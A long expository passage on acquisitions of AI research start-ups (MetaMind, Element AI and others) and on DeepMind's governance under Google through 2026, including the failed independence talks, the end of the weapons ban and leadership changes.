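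Suppose the text is "Ann picked up the ball. Bob went to the garden. Ann went to the kitchen", and the question is where the ball is. The sentence that holds the answer does not contain the word "ball", so a program that only searches for sentences resembling the question will miss it. The network therefore reads the text more than once. On the first pass, the question makes it attend to the first sentence, and it stores the fact that Ann has the ball. On the second pass, it selects sentences relevant to the question and to Ann, and finds the kitchen.

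The attention works through a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each sentence by comparing it with the question and with whatever it has in memory. As it moves through the text it keeps a running summary h, which it updates at sentence s by

new h = g · u(s, h) + (1 − g) · h

where u is a small network that blends the sentence into the summary. If g is 0, the summary passes the sentence unchanged. If g is 1, the sentence gets its full effect. At the end of the text the network merges the summary into its memory and asks itself whether it now knows enough. If it does, another network writes the answer, and if not, it starts another pass with the updated memory.

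As Socher said, the model beat everyone else's on three tasks: a set of simple question-answering puzzles from Facebook, judging sentiment, and labelling parts of speech. On two of the three, it won by very little. Its average on the Facebook puzzles was 93.6%, against 93.3% for Facebook's own program. The training data for those puzzles also marked which sentences mattered, which ordinary text does not do. In March 2016, a month before the sale, Caiming Xiong, Stephen Merity and Socher published a version that didn't need these marks and could also answer questions about pictures.

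Socher's policy at MetaMind was to apply for a patent before publishing, and to hold some ideas back for a while. He saw only a mild conflict between publishing and business, since an algorithm is usually a small part of a product and rivals would still need the people, data and engineering.

### The sale to Salesforce

The companies announced the sale on 4 April 2016. *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that the service would end on 4 May for free users and on 4 June for monthly subscribers. According to VentureBeat, Socher wrote that MetaMind would delete both groups' data after 11 April. Customers who had built the classifiers into their own applications had two months to replace them.

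Salesforce planned to use the technology in its own software, which companies use to keep track of their customers. It had already bought several small AI firms, including PredictionIO that same year, but the analyst Patrick Moorhead told CIO that it was "many years behind" its competitors (*Salesforce buys AI specialist MetaMind to avoid being ‘flanked’*). Socher promised that the research would continue and that the company would still fill its open positions. Six months later, at a conference in Toronto, he said he had sold because his team had done good research but needed far more sales and marketing to take the technology further, which Salesforce had plenty of. Founders who had sold to Amazon and Uber gave similar reasons at the conference (Vanian 2016, *Why These Artificial Intelligence Startups Joined Salesforce, Amazon, and Uber*).

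Neither company announced a price, but Salesforce (2016) reported in its next quarterly filing to American regulators that it had paid about $32.8 million in cash, net of MetaMind's own cash. It recorded $31.2 million of this, or 95%, as goodwill, the accounting term for whatever a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. Salesforce had also just bought SteelBrick, a software company with customers, for which it recorded $49.2 million of technology, customer relationships and similar assets. It recorded almost none for MetaMind. Accountants do not count a team of employees as a separate asset, so what a buyer pays for a research group's staff is recorded as goodwill.

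Salesforce also took over $5.5 million of MetaMind shares and options that staff had not yet earned, and treated $5.0 million of that as payment for future work, which made it in effect retention pay. The amount is small next to the cash price, perhaps because Salesforce could also offer new grants of its own shares, which would not count toward the cost of the purchase.

Benioff owned more than 10% of MetaMind and received about $6.0 million. A chief executive who buys a company he partly owns has a reason to overpay, so firms must disclose such payments. Benioff's incentive was small, since he was a billionaire and most of any overpayment would have gone to other people.

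MetaMind sold for $32.8 million. It had ten employees at its launch and kept hiring, so the price per employee was probably at most $3.3 million, compared with $14.7 million for DNNresearch three years earlier. MetaMind's founder was a rising researcher but not a famous one, and there is no sign of an auction. Still, the price was about four times what the investors had put in, after less than two years.

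### The lab at Salesforce

Socher became Salesforce's chief scientist, and his group became Salesforce Research. In 2017 Salesforce brought back MetaMind's main product, an image classifier that customers could train with their own pictures, and began selling it as Einstein Vision.

The group published more after the sale than before. In 2016 it released WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that researchers used for years to test language models. In 2017 it addressed a weakness in word vectors, which gave a word such as "bank" the same numbers whether the text concerned rivers or money. The researchers trained a network to translate English into German, which requires distinguishing such meanings, and then reused the network's internal vectors for other tasks. Other groups soon got much better results by doing the same with networks trained to predict missing words, which required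 no translations.

The *Natural Language Decathlon*, a 2018 paper, returned to the idea behind the dynamic memory network. Bryan McCann, Socher and two colleagues rewrote ten tasks, including translation, summarising and sentiment, as plain English questions about a passage of text, and trained one model on all ten. Salesforce presented it as the first attempt to capture so much of language in a single general model. In 2019 OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 cited this work as evidence that a single model could infer its task from the text it was given. OpenAI went further by showing that a model could learn such tasks merely by learning to predict the next word. The World Economic Forum's short biography of Socher credits him with inventing prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a language model. That is generous, but the Decathlon can fairly be considered one of its precursors.

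Socher left in 2020. Silvio Savarese, a Stanford professor who works on computer vision, has led the lab since April 2021, according to Sea's *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, and its research is now much broader than it was under Socher. Its researchers trained a model on protein sequences and used it to design working enzymes, released models that write code, and built BLIP-2, a widely used method for connecting an existing language model to images. Salesforce's *Caiming Xiong* lists Xiong's posts, including ones on a trillion-token public dataset of mixed text and images and a family of models for software agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software. Xiong, who came with MetaMind and rose to run much of the lab's research, left to help found Socher's newest company in 2026.

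In March 2026 the lab launched AI Foundry, a programme that brings in customers and academics to turn research into products faster. According to Salesforce, Savarese justified it by arguing that the important problems for businesses now lie in the systems around the models rather than in the models themselves. This view suits a company with no frontier model of its own, but it may well be right. The lab's research has moved in the same direction. Salesforce (2026) lists nine papers at the main NeurIPS conference in December 2026, mostly on agents. According to one, automatically designed teams of agents cost up to ten times as much to run as a single agent and perform no better. Salesforce sells agents, so the lab evidently still has some freedom to publish results that are awkward for the company.

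### Socher after Salesforce

Socher and McCann founded You.com in 2020, with Benioff again among the first investors. It started as a search engine for the public and now sells web search to developers of AI models. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in 2025. Socher also co-founded AIX Ventures, a fund that invests in young AI companies.

His newest company is Recursive Superintelligence, which he started in early 2026 with seven co-founders. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* lists them, including Xiong, Tim Rocktäschel, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Jeff Clune, who was at Uber's AI lab. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent, Alphabet, helped lead the investment. The founders want to build an AI system that improves itself by proposing changes to its own code, running the experiments and checking the results. AI research comes first, and Socher hopes to move on to physics, chemistry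 and biology.

In May 2026 Recursive raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had more than 25 employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026), and fewer than 30, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), which also reported that it had no product. The valuation works out to between $155 million and $186 million per employee. Salesforce paid about a fifth of the lower figure for MetaMind's entire staff. In July Recursive agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon (2026), about fifty times what MetaMind raised in total. This much money lets a founder wait far longer for a buyer, though Recursive will also spend it far faster than MetaMind did.

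### Seven more companies

Google bought Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory on the same day in October 2014, for undisclosed prices, and put both teams into DeepMind. The two companies came out of the University of Oxford and had seven founding researchers between them. Dark Blue Labs, whose founders included Nando de Freitas and Phil Blunsom, worked on getting computers to understand language. Vision Factory worked on object recognition. Two of its founders, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, had just come second in ImageNet's 2014 classification contest with a network that was simpler and deeper than most, and that other researchers widely copied. Three of the seven founders were professors who kept part-time posts at Oxford, and Google gave money to their departments.

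Five years later most of the seven were still at DeepMind. Simonyan had by then worked on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. Edward Grefenstette of Dark Blue Labs had moved to Facebook. More of the group left later. Blunsom went to the Canadian start-up Cohere, and Simonyan co-founded Inflection in 2022. Microsoft hired him and Inflection's staff two years later.

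Whetlab automated the tedious work of choosing settings for training a neural network, such as the number of layers and the size of each adjustment. A bad choice can ruin the result. Whetlab's software used past trials to build a statistical model of how a network's performance depended on its settings, then picked the next trial where the model predicted a good result or its prediction was very uncertain. Ryan Adams, a Harvard professor, founded the company with four colleagues. Twitter bought it in June 2015 for an undisclosed sum and closed the service to customers within a month. The team joined Cortex, Twitter's machine-learning group. By 2020 all five founders had left, Adams for Princeton and the other four for Google.

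Geometric Intelligence set out to make AI that learns from few examples. Its chief executive was Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and persistent critic of deep learning. His co-founders included Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, and Kenneth Stanley, who had spent years evolving neural networks by mutation and selection. Uber bought the company in December 2016 for an undisclosed price, when it had fifteen people and no product. The team became the core of Uber AI Labs. Marcus left after about four months, and Ghahramani later became Uber's chief scientist.

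Much of the lab's original work had little to do with taxis. Its best-known program, Go-Explore, mastered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players must do many things correctly before they score. DeepMind's early game-playing programs had made almost no progress in it. Go-Explore saves promising places it has reached, returns to one, and explores from there, so it does not have to rediscover the route each time. The lab also released Pyro, a free tool for building statistical models.

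In May 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for rides, Uber cut about 6,700 jobs in two rounds. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, closed AI Labs in the second round, along with other activities outside the core business. Uber had lost $8.5 billion in 2019, so the lab would have been at risk even without the pandemic. By the end of 2020 Uber had also agreed to hand its self-driving unit, the part of the company with the clearest need for AI research, to the start-up Aurora. Clune and Stanley went to OpenAI. *Nature* published the Go-Explore paper in February 2021, nine months after the lab closed.

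Former University of Waterloo students founded Maluuba in 2011 and began with a voice assistant for phones. The company later opened a research lab in Montreal, with Bengio as an adviser, to work on machines that read and converse. Microsoft bought Maluuba in January 2017 for an undisclosed price. That June the team's software reached the maximum score of 999,990 on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man by splitting the job among more than 150 small agents, each assigned to one thing, such as a single pellet or ghost. The lab became Microsoft Research Montréal and was still running five years after the purchase, but the voice assistant disappeared.

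Xnor.ai came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle. Its founders, Ali Farhadi and Mohammad Rastegari, had shown how to run image recognition on very cheap chips by restricting a network's numbers to +1 and −1. Each number then needs one bit of memory instead of 32, and the chip can replace most multiplications with a fast logical operation called XNOR. Apple bought the company in January 2020 for about $200 million, according to the Seattle news site GeekWire. Xnor.ai had raised about $15 million. Wyze, a maker of cheap home cameras, lost the person-detection feature that Xnor.ai had supplied. As usual, Apple did not explain its plans. By 2025 Farhadi was back at the Allen Institute as its chief executive.

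Vicarious, founded in 2010, wanted to build general AI by borrowing more from the brain than deep learning does. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both invested. Its researchers, led by Dileep George, attracted attention with a program that learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots, from far fewer examples than a deep network needs. The company later turned to selling robots for packing and sorting. In April 2022 Alphabet bought it for a reported $100 million, less than it had raised. The robotics business went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robot software company, and George's research group went to DeepMind.

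### Element AI

Bengio, the best-known scientist among these companies' founders, co-founded Element AI in Montreal in October 2016. His co-founders included Nicolas Chapados, a machine-learning researcher who had studied with him, and Jean-François Gagné, who had already sold a software company and became chief executive. They planned to bring university research to large firms that could not hire their own experts. Professors could work with the company part-time and keep their university posts, which answered a common complaint that industry was drawing researchers away from universities.

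Eight months after its founding, Element raised $102 million, which was unusually large for a first major round at the time. It had no established product. Its investors, including Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, were betting on Bengio's reputation and on the common belief that every big company would soon need AI. In September 2019 it raised another $151 million, partly from Quebec's public pension fund and the provincial government, at a valuation above $600 million. By then it had offices on three continents and around 500 employees.

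Element's sales did not keep up. Most of its early work was consulting for banks, insurers and manufacturers, and each project started with the customer's untidy data and produced software that suited only that customer. Such work can support a consultancy that keeps its staff busy and charges enough, but Element paid research-lab salaries and had a valuation that assumed it would sell the same software many times over. It developed products for general sale, but slowly, and large firms took a long time to move from a trial to a contract. Meanwhile, the free tools from Google and Facebook kept improving, so a bank with a few good engineers could do more of the work itself.

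If each of the company's 500 employees cost $150,000 a year, including offices, its annual spending would have been $75 million, and the 2019 round would have lasted only about two years without revenue. Investors like to see progress well before the money runs out. In 2020, many large firms stopped taking on experimental projects.

ServiceNow, an American company whose software manages office requests such as IT repairs, announced on 30 November 2020 that it would buy Element. It did not disclose the terms at first, but The Globe and Mail, a Toronto newspaper, obtained a shareholder document that put the price at $230 million. Element had raised $257 million. If every investor had a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders, they would have recovered only 89 cents of each dollar invested and ordinary shareholders would have received nothing. That fits the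 newspaper's finding that the sale mostly wiped out the founders' stakes. Fourteen months earlier, investors had valued the company at more than two and a half times the sale price.

ServiceNow wanted the scientists and engineers, not all 500 employees, so the average price of $460,000 a head makes the deal look cheaper than it was. It offered jobs to most of the scientists and engineers and wound down the business with existing customers. The company, which had raised money to bring AI to every industry, ended up working for one software firm. Some Canadians also resented that public money had helped to build a team for an American buyer.

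The sale turned out rather well for the research group. Chapados stayed to lead it, and Bengio became an adviser. The group ran the BigCode project with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In 2023 the project released StarCoder, a model that writes programs, and anyone could inspect its training data. The group was still publishing in 2025. ServiceNow could fund it from software subscriptions, a source of income that Element had never managed to build.

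### Common outcomes

| Company | Year of sale | Buyer | Fate of the product | Fate of the research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Blue Labs | 2014 | Google | None on the market | Joined DeepMind; most stayed five years |
| Vision Factory | 2014 | Google | None on the market | Joined DeepMind; most stayed five years |
| Whetlab | 2015 | Twitter | Closed within a month | All five founders gone by 2020 |
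| MetaMind | 2016 | Salesforce | Closed within two months; image classifier returned as a Salesforce service | Became Salesforce's lab, still active in 2026; founder left in 2020 |
| Geometric Intelligence | 2016 | Uber | None on the market | Became Uber AI Labs, which closed in May 2020 |
| Maluuba | 2017 | Microsoft | Voice assistant dropped | Became Microsoft Research Montréal, still running in 2022 |
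| Xnor.ai | 2020 | Apple | Withdrawn from customers | Absorbed; one founder back at the Allen Institute by 2025 |
| Element AI | 2020 | ServiceNow | Wound down | Became ServiceNow's research group, still publishing in 2025 |
| Vicarious | 2022 | Alphabet | Robotics business moved to Intrinsic | Joined DeepMind |

Losing the product was the most common outcome. Every company in this section that had customers either closed its service or passed it to the buyer, usually within weeks. Customers of a research start-up should probably expect this and keep a copy of their data.

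The research groups lasted longer. Four buyers turned their purchase into a lab, and three of those labs were still working about five years later. Uber closed its lab, most likely because of its finances, since Go-Explore was as good as anything the other three produced in those years. Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow had steady income from business software and could keep funding a lab through a bad year. These are only four cases, all well-known companies, so the list surely leaves out some start-ups whose research stopped as soon as they were sold.

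Investors did best where a company had raised little and sold early. Xnor.ai sold for about thirteen times what it had raised, and MetaMind for about four times. The two companies that had raised the most, Element AI and Vicarious, sold for less than their investors had put in. A large funding round lets a research company stay independent for several more years, but it also raises the sale price the founders need to make money. A buyer who mainly wants the scientists has no reason to pay that much.

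## DeepMind inside Google, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind is the best available test of whether conditions written into a sale can protect a research lab. Its founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook partly to get those conditions. After the sale, they negotiated for years to make the promised oversight of AGI something Google could not undo. Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015, ended those talks in 2021. In the meantime, it had funded research on a scale that no other backer of the period would plausibly have matched.

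### A safety board that met once

Mallaby gives the fullest account of the talks in his biography of Hassabis and in the magazine Colossus in March 2026. The promised safety board met only once, in 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX. That December Musk and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit lab founded largely to keep Google from being the only company with AGI. Ilya Sutskever, who had joined Google when it bought DNNresearch, left to run OpenAI's research.

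Google had let an outsider into the discussion of its most ambitious project, and he then backed a competitor. After that, any Google executive who disliked outside oversight had a good argument against it. Choosing other members would only partly have solved the problem, because people who know enough about AGI to oversee a lab, and care enough to give up the time, tend to have plans of their own. Google also never published a list of the members, so nobody outside could ask them whether they still met.

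DeepMind's health business was overseen more openly. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney failure. The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospitals had broken the law by sharing the records. DeepMind had by then appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers with a budget to commission their own audits, and the panel published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, which ended the panel.

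Google announced its own outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members.

### Nine seats

DeepMind's founders wanted more than another advisory panel. One proposal in their talks with Alphabet was a governing board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either side would need to win over at least two of the independents to reach a majority of five. The independents would therefore decide a dispute between the two sides over a dangerous system, so it would matter greatly who chose them.

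Another weakness of the proposal was that English company law lets a majority shareholder remove directors by a simple vote, regardless of their contracts. If Alphabet kept all the shares, it could replace the other six members as soon as it lost an important vote, unless the company's constitution gave someone else the power to stop it.

DeepMind's founders also wanted it to become what they called a "global interest company". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. The usual British structure of this kind is the company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so a buyer cannot take it over by buying shares. The members promise to pay a token sum, often £1, if the company fails, and they own nothing they could sell.

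The founders also prepared to leave if Alphabet refused. Their plan relied on $5 billion in pledges from outside backers, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion. Because Google owned DeepMind's shares, code, patents and name, the founders would have had to resign and invite their colleagues to follow.

The $5 billion in pledges was almost eight times what Google had paid for DeepMind. Judging by its revenue and loss, DeepMind spent roughly £740 million in 2019, or about $1 billion. At that rate the pledges would have lasted five years, and Hoffman's offer alone about one year. But DeepMind's costs were climbing every year, and a new lab would have had to buy its own compute at market prices.

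By 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, a summary of the main terms agreed before lawyers draft a binding contract. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, which was about twice what DeepMind was then spending. The deal would have let the lab grow without looking for other investors, but it would also have left the lab dependent on a single source of money, with payments ending in the late 2020s.

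### What each side could threaten

The founders' power came from the staff. Google had valued DeepMind by its number of scientists, and if they left, Google would be left with code and patents worth a fraction of the price. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had made the team famous, and OpenAI had shown that rich people would fund a rival lab.

Google's power over DeepMind grew with every year that DeepMind spent Google's money. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reports that Google forgave a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019. Until then, an independent DeepMind would have owed its former parent more than twice the price of the 2014 sale. Forgiving the debt cost Google little, because it owned DeepMind outright. Researchers also held Alphabet shares that they would lose by leaving early. English courts,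 unlike Californian ones, enforce reasonable clauses that keep an employee from joining a competitor for some months.

Compute mattered most. Hassabis had turned Musk down in 2014 because Google had the computers, and by 2021 the most capable programs needed far more of them. The results of GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI published in 2020, suggested that progress would come from whoever could afford the biggest training runs. A lab that left Google in 2018 would have given up an advantage, but one that left in 2021 might have been unable to compete at all.

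Alphabet's interests also changed over this period. In 2018 DeepMind was an expensive unit with a famous board-game program, and a ten-year commitment in exchange for looser control may have seemed tolerable. Three years later AI was becoming the centre of Google's business, which gave Alphabet more reason to keep control. Alphabet has not explained its decision, so this is an inference from the timing. It fits the sequence better than the idea that Google was never serious, because talks that were never serious would probably not have reached a figure of $15 billion.

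Meanwhile, Mustafa Suleyman, the founder who cared most about oversight, went on leave in August 2019 after staff complained about how he managed people. He later apologised for his management. He moved to a policy job at Google that December and left the company in 2022 to co-found Inflection. In April 2021 managers told DeepMind's staff that the talks were over. The Journal reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

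### What the money bought

DeepMind had about seventy-five employees when Google bought it. It had more than 1,000 when it announced its first profit, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The article put staff costs at £473 million in 2019 and said many of the leading researchers earned £1 million a year or more. Because DeepMind Technologies is a British company, it has to file accounts, which show unusually clearly what an owner will pay for such staff.

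| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £103m | £470m loss |
| 2019 | £266m | £477m loss |
| 2020 | £826m | £44m profit |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £113m profit |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £174m profit |

The jump in 2020 came from DeepMind's only significant customer, its owner. ITPro mentioned suspicions of creative accounting. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes the entire turnover as payment for research from other companies in the Alphabet group. Tax rules require companies in a group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and a common method is to charge costs plus a margin. DeepMind's turnover exceeded its administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and about 19% in 2024. Its profit therefore reflects the price Alphabet set for its own research and is almost no guide to what DeepMind could earn alone.

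The same accounts show that little of an independent organisation remained by then. Other Alphabet companies employed the whole workforce, and neither of the company's two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, was a founder. The founders had once discussed ten years of financial support, but Google's written assurance was for at least twelve months, a routine promise that lets directors sign off a subsidiary's accounts.

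DeepMind lost almost £950 million in 2018 and 2019 alone. The results that made it famous had no obvious commercial use, but its software cut the energy Google used to cool some data centres by up to 40%, and its WaveNet program gave Google's voice assistant a more natural voice.

AlphaGo shows what Google's computers contributed. Go players have around 250 legal moves on a typical turn, far too many for a program to follow every line of play. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from strong human games to guess which moves were worth considering, and improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The program then explored possible continuations many thousands of times before each move. At every point in a continuation it chose the move with the highest value of

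Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result that the move has led to so far, P is the probability the first network gives it, n is how often the program has tried it, and N is how often it has tried all the moves there. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. A promising move that the program has hardly tried gets a large bonus from the second term, which shrinks as n grows, so the search gradually comes to rely on actual results. At the end the program played whichever move it had tried most.

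More computers let AlphaGo examine more possible sequences of moves. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015 ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. It won 77% of its games against a single-machine version of the program. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen international titles, four games to one. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, led the work, and Fortune (2026) listed AlphaGo among the lab's landmark achievements when he left to start his own company.

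AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and thousands of such hints narrow down the shape. DeepMind won the field's blind prediction contest in 2018, then largely rebuilt the program and won again in 2020 with a median score above 92 out of 100. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. By July 2022 the company had released more than 200 million predicted structures for anyone to use. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

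AlphaFold is the strongest case for DeepMind's sale to Google. Training the final model took the equivalent of one or two hundred graphics processors for a few weeks, which a well-funded start-up could have bought. A start-up would have found it much harder to pay a large team for several years to work on a problem with no customers, and then to give the result away. Google gave DeepMind both computers and time, and time was the more important of the two for AlphaFold.

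### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind remained separate from the rest of Google until April 2023. Google had another AI lab, Google Brain, which Hinton's group had joined after the auction at Lake Tahoe. The two labs had competed for years, sometimes duplicating each other's work. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this duplication look wasteful, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged the labs as Google DeepMind with Hassabis in charge. Bloomberg, cited in Fortune (2023), reported that the rush to catch up was demoralising Google's workers, some of whom thought the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms.

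Hassabis gained a great deal of power from this. He now ran nearly all of Google's advanced AI research, with more staff and more compute than any spun-out lab could have offered. But the merger also undermined the conditions of 2014 in a way that nobody had to announce. The promise about armies had cost Google little while DeepMind had nothing to sell, but once the merged lab was building Gemini, the model behind Google's products, every customer of Google's cloud business was a potential customer for DeepMind's technology. Keeping the promise would have meant turning away some of the world's largest governments. (In the 2024 accounts DeepMind's directors wrote that the merger had no impact on the company's operations, which was presumably true of a company with no employees.)

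Google DeepMind also tightened its publishing rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company now waited six months before releasing strategically important papers on generative AI. Researchers had to persuade more people before they could publish a paper, and one said he could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design that Google researchers invented and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Some staff said managers had held back results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

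The evidence for the delay in publishing comes from unnamed staff, though the company did not deny that its process had changed. Nobody has reported that freedom to publish was a condition of the sale, and the founders may not have thought to ask for it. In 2014 labs recruited researchers by publishing, and Google had no reason to object.

### The end of the weapons ban

According to Hassabis, the agreement to sell DeepMind to Google barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The same year Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

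On 4 February 2025 Google dropped both prohibitions from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. The new principles kept a general commitment to international law and human rights. In an interview afterwards Hassabis said that the principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the two prohibitions.

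Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who worked on AI safety, gives an insider's account of Google's deal with the Pentagon in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an independent AI company, refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to check compliance, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied. Google signed in April. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, and he left in June.

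Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge, spoken publicly against autonomous weapons and backed Anthropic in court. Turner believes a threat would have won at least some binding terms, and because there were none, he infers that Dean never made one. He is guessing about a private conversation, and he lost the argument. His account of his own proposal is firmer and more telling. The founder who had negotiated the military condition received a detailed plan for saving some of it, but the plan went no further than the policy department.

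Press reports describe the contract as looser than OpenAI's, but Google has not published it. The 2014 sale agreement is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke the condition, got the founders' consent to drop it, or relied on wording that let it lapse.

### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which does not mention a board for him to chair. They presented it as something Hassabis wanted, so that he could concentrate on the arrival of AGI, which he believes is close.

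Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Facebook had tried to hire away in 2013, took over the daily running of the lab and Gemini. He reports to Pichai and has the title of senior vice president, so DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Dean left the same day to start a company with Google's backing. The lab was under pressure because its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

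People disagree about how much this changed. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (*Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, 2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day.

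Peers may well be right about the daily work, but the engineers could also be right about the trend. If Hassabis had already handed over most decisions, the lab lost its independence earlier than the announcement suggests. The formal change still matters because Hassabis had founded the lab and negotiated its conditions, and as chief executive he could refuse to do something, whereas as an advisory chair he has to persuade his successor.

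Three weeks later Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about ninety people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Its members told managers that they would have less independence and see less of the Gemini teams' work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that they also worried about becoming worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

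Moving testers away from the people whose work they test can be a good idea, which is why auditors sit outside the departments they audit. But auditors need access to the books, and they usually report to somebody with no stake in a flattering result, whereas a lobbying department has such a stake. Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in April 2024, when it moved other responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

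### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had come to see such negotiations as futile. He had first wanted safety to depend on rules that would hold whether or not people trusted one another. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

This argument has considerable merit. Every version of independence the founders discussed needed a funder, and the most advanced one relied on Alphabet. A lab that expects $1.5 billion a year from a company will be reluctant to defy it, whatever its constitution allows. Legal control can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the undisputed right to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A cautious, independent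 DeepMind would also not have slowed its rivals, whereas inside Google Hassabis ran one of the few labs that set the pace of AI development.

Mallaby's book appeared, however, before the Pentagon deal and before Hassabis stepped down. The deal was the kind of decision Hassabis had wanted a say in. Turner concedes that his presence may have prevented something worse, but points out that the employees who objected obtained no binding terms. Hassabis's influence also depended on Pichai's trust, and Pichai could change his role at any time.

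The failure of the talks is also weak evidence against legal protection itself, because none of the proposed structures took effect. The board of nine never met, and Alphabet never gave up its shares. DeepMind failed to win this protection after the sale, when its owner had no competitor for the company. In January 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk were all interested, and the founders used that advantage to get promises that Google could stop keeping whenever it chose.

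Google's promises would have been hard to enforce. Usually only the parties to a sale contract can sue over it, and here those were the former shareholders. Google had paid them in full, and a court normally awards damages for financial loss, which a former investor does not suffer when Google sells software to an army. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its word, but somebody has to ask for that order, and the founders would have had to sue their own employer. The safety board might have objected, but it had stopped meeting.

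In 2014, DeepMind's founders could have asked for a "golden share" with a veto on military use and put it in the hands of a charitable trust. The British government had kept such a share, which carries the right to veto certain changes, when it privatised companies such as Rolls-Royce. Under English law a company cannot normally remove the rights of a separate class of shares without the holders' consent, so Google could not have voted the veto away. The trust would have needed money for lawyers and a right to see DeepMind's contracts. The owner could still have moved the researchers to another subsidiary, as Alphabet later did for its own reasons, so a well-drafted veto would have had to apply to the technology wherever it moved, as well as to the company.

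Google might have refused to accept an outside veto. Facebook had turned down even the weaker conditions, and a veto would have lowered the price any buyer was willing to pay. The founders would probably have had to accept less money or stay independent with a lead investor who had stopped investing. But that was the choice they faced in 2014, and the later talks only postponed it.

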